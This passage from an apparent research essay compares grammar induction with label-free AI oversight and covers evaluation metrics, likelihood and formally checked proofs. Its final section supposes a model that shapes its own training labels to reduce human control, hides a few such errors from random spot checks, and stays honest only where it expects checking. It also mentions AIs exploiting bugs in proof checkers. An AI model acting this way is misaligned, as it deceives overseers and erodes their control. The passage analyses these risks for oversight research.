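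A more forgiving measure, neutral edge direction, counts a word as correct if the parser attaches it to its treebank head, to one of its treebank dependents, or to its head's head. On this measure the original DMV scored 66.6% instead of 34.6%. In the artificial language where the most likely grammar made determiners the heads of nouns, accuracy would rise from 50% to 100%.

Neutral edge direction can also be too lenient. Linguists agree that "house" is the head of "big house", but the measure doesn't penalize a parser for reversing this link, so Schwartz and colleagues recommend reporting ordinary accuracy as well. *Preliminary results for dependency induction* gives both scores for eight entries in a comparison across several languages. Ordinary accuracy ranged from 45% to 63%, while neutral edge direction ranged only from 75% to 82%. Some of the differences between parsers may therefore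 have been differences in convention, although a lenient measure tends to bring any scores closer together.

Some errors are not a matter of convention. No linguist would defend the phrase that Pereira and Schabes's grammar formed from "Francisco" and a full stop. A chosen standard can also be clear enough to show that a parser is wrong. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), human annotators agreed on 94.17% of dependencies in newspaper text. But *THIVLVC* (2026), which describes a Latin parser, reports that a test set annotated the same construction in two ways, so a parser that treats it consistently must be marked wrong in some cases.

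Annotators often save time by correcting a parser's output instead of starting from scratch. In the 2016 paper, annotations made this way were biased towards the parser's choices. People who supervise AI by editing a model's answers might be biased towards the model's mistakes in the same way.

Parsing scores exaggerate how often parsers were wrong, because some of the counted errors are only differences in convention. This doesn't excuse a label-free method's wrong answers to factual questions, including arithmetic. The remainder problem described earlier has one correct answer, and no alternative convention makes the model's majority answer right.

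Helpfulness and values are more like treebank trees, because people choose the standard. A method that finds a different coherent standard could be defended in the same way as a parser that follows Abney. But a few mechanical rules can convert one tree convention into another, and the choice between them usually matters little. If an assistant learns to treat pleasing users as helpful, when its developers meant informing them, the difference is harder to correct and harms users.

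The reader who had been replicating ICM also ran it on moral dilemmas and thought that, somewhat like PCA, it had found a way to explain a major source of variance. But the main way moral answers differ may not be the way developers want an assistant to judge them. When the standard is a matter of choice, someone has to tell the model which standard to use.

### Good predictions without correct trees

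Language models train on likelihood, the objective that often failed to produce good parse trees, and they write well without anyone giving them trees. An optimist might conclude that researchers were wrong to want the trees, and that those who worry about whether a label-free method has found the "true" hidden answer are repeating the mistake.

People could do without parse trees because most of them had wanted trees as a step towards something else, such as translation, and they could judge a translation directly. In oversight, people want the hidden answer itself. If someone asks an AI whether a drug trial is safe, a fluent and plausible report is useless if its verdict is wrong.

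De Marcken made a similar distinction in his 1996 thesis, *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*. He explained how a learner can use probabilistic models to choose among the many grammars consistent with the evidence, but cautioned that learning may not produce the desired form of grammar unless the class of models meets certain conditions.

Likelihood can even favour a wrong answer over a right one. Suppose 80% of the texts that answer a question give a popular wrong answer and 20% give the right one. A model that reproduces these frequencies needs 0.72 bits per answer on average. A model that assigns the right answer a probability of 0.99 needs 5.3 bits. Training on likelihood therefore favours the first model, which is wrong four times out of five, and more text of the same kind won't change this.

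There is some evidence that models trained to predict text also learn its hidden structure. *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* trained a model to predict missing words, requiring only that every word attach to some other word. The resulting links correlated well with the dependencies that linguists annotated. The thesis suggests that some of these dependencies may be efficient routes for passing information through a sentence. Facts could help prediction for similar reasons, since a model that encodes where Paris is will predict many texts better than one that doesn't.

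Even if a model has the information, its answers may not reflect it. Wiblin, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, writes that current language models may represent truths internally but answer as some persona would. Bengio proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would use a different training objective and data format so that people could ask directly what the model represents as true.

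A model might also tell people what they already believe, like the second reporter in the diamond example. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, such a model correctly dismisses a superstition and says it is completely honest. But when asked for an important superintelligent insight, it blames all problems on the questioner's outgroup.

Oversight therefore needs correct hidden answers, except when those answers eventually become observable. For example, anyone can check a weather forecast the next day. Wen suggests training AI on tasks that are too hard for people but have known answers, such as predicting the results of research. On those tasks, a score for prediction measures what people care about. The success of language models is encouraging for this kind of work, but it is much weaker evidence about questions whose answers we never learn.

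### Answers that a machine can check

In some fields a program can check answers, so researchers need neither labels nor coherence. Mathematics is now the best example. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

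They gave four reasons for their confidence. Experts in number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independently written proof checkers accepted the proof.

Nobody had to follow the argument to do any of this. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives a 265-page draft explanation for human readers, and two days after the release it still depended on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. People could be sure that the result was right while they were still working out why. This is what scalable oversight aims for, and the argument from grammar induction does not apply here, because the checker accepts only valid proofs,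 however coherent an invalid one might look.

The checker still leaves people to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that made the statement trivially true would be worse, because the proof would pass every check and establish nothing interesting.

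Such mismatches occur in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper.

Checking the statement can be too much work for people. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the theorem, and considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. Presumably a garbled definition would make the theorem false, and then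 no proof could exist. This reasoning is plausible, but it relies on coherence to show that the definitions are right, which is the one thing the proof checker can't verify.

Proof checkers also need to be verified, because they can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that the number of bugs found in proof checkers spiked in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen any AI do this without being asked to, but wrote a new checker with its own formal proof of soundness. The certification of the Riemann proof used this checker.

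Most of the tasks that motivate label-free training have no such checker. No program can decide whether advice was helpful, a policy was fair, or an explanation was honest. *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes the same point about conceptual research, where people evaluate ideas mainly by thinking about them, a method it calls comparatively underpowered. It also suggests that AI could first automate empirical alignment research, which is easier to evaluate, and use the results to improve methods for evaluating the rest.

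The conclusion therefore applies only to problems whose answers no external checker can verify, and this set of problems shrinks whenever somebody finds a way to state one formally.

### Models with a stake in the labels

EM's errors in grammar induction followed from the text and the model. They did not benefit the grammar or depend on whether linguists would check a particular sentence. A capable AI system might be different, because the labels it produces help determine what its next version will be like. If it has preferences about that version, it might favour labels that serve them. This is a conceptual argument, not an experimental finding. Canavan and colleagues note that their experiments do not address scheming AI systems that might deliberately interfere with elicitation.

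A label-free score offers little protection against a model that favors self-serving labels, because the model supplies the numbers used to compute the score. Under ICM, the model could make a set of self-serving labels coherent by assigning each one a high probability given the others. Under majority voting, it would only have to give the same self-serving answer every time.

Such errors could be few and hard to find. Suppose a model labels 1,000 plans as safe or unsafe, and 20 of them would reduce human control over the model. If it gets only those 20 wrong, its accuracy is 98%. Someone who checks 50 labels at random has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the 20, and will notice the error only if they can judge that plan themselves. The errors also all favor plans that reduce human control, so they would not cancel out in a large batch as unrelated mistakes do.

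A model with a stake in the labels would also undermine validation on easier questions. The bad grammar that Jin and Schuler's criterion selected for Slovenian was an accident, and testing more languages would have given a better estimate of how often such accidents happen. But if a model answers honestly wherever it expects people to be able to check, good results on easy questions are no evidence about how it answers hard ones, no matter how many easy questions people use.

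For any of this to happen, the model must have preferences about its own training and some idea of which answers people can check. ICM normally starts from a model trained only to predict text, which may have no such preferences. Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to be a predictor with no goals, which Wiblin compares to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is. The risk seems greater when a model that already acts as an agent produces the rewards for its own further training.

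Human labels would not solve the problem completely, because a model that can predict which answers its graders will approve can produce those answers. But graders do penalise self-serving answers they can recognise, and a score that the model computes from its own outputs includes no such penalty.
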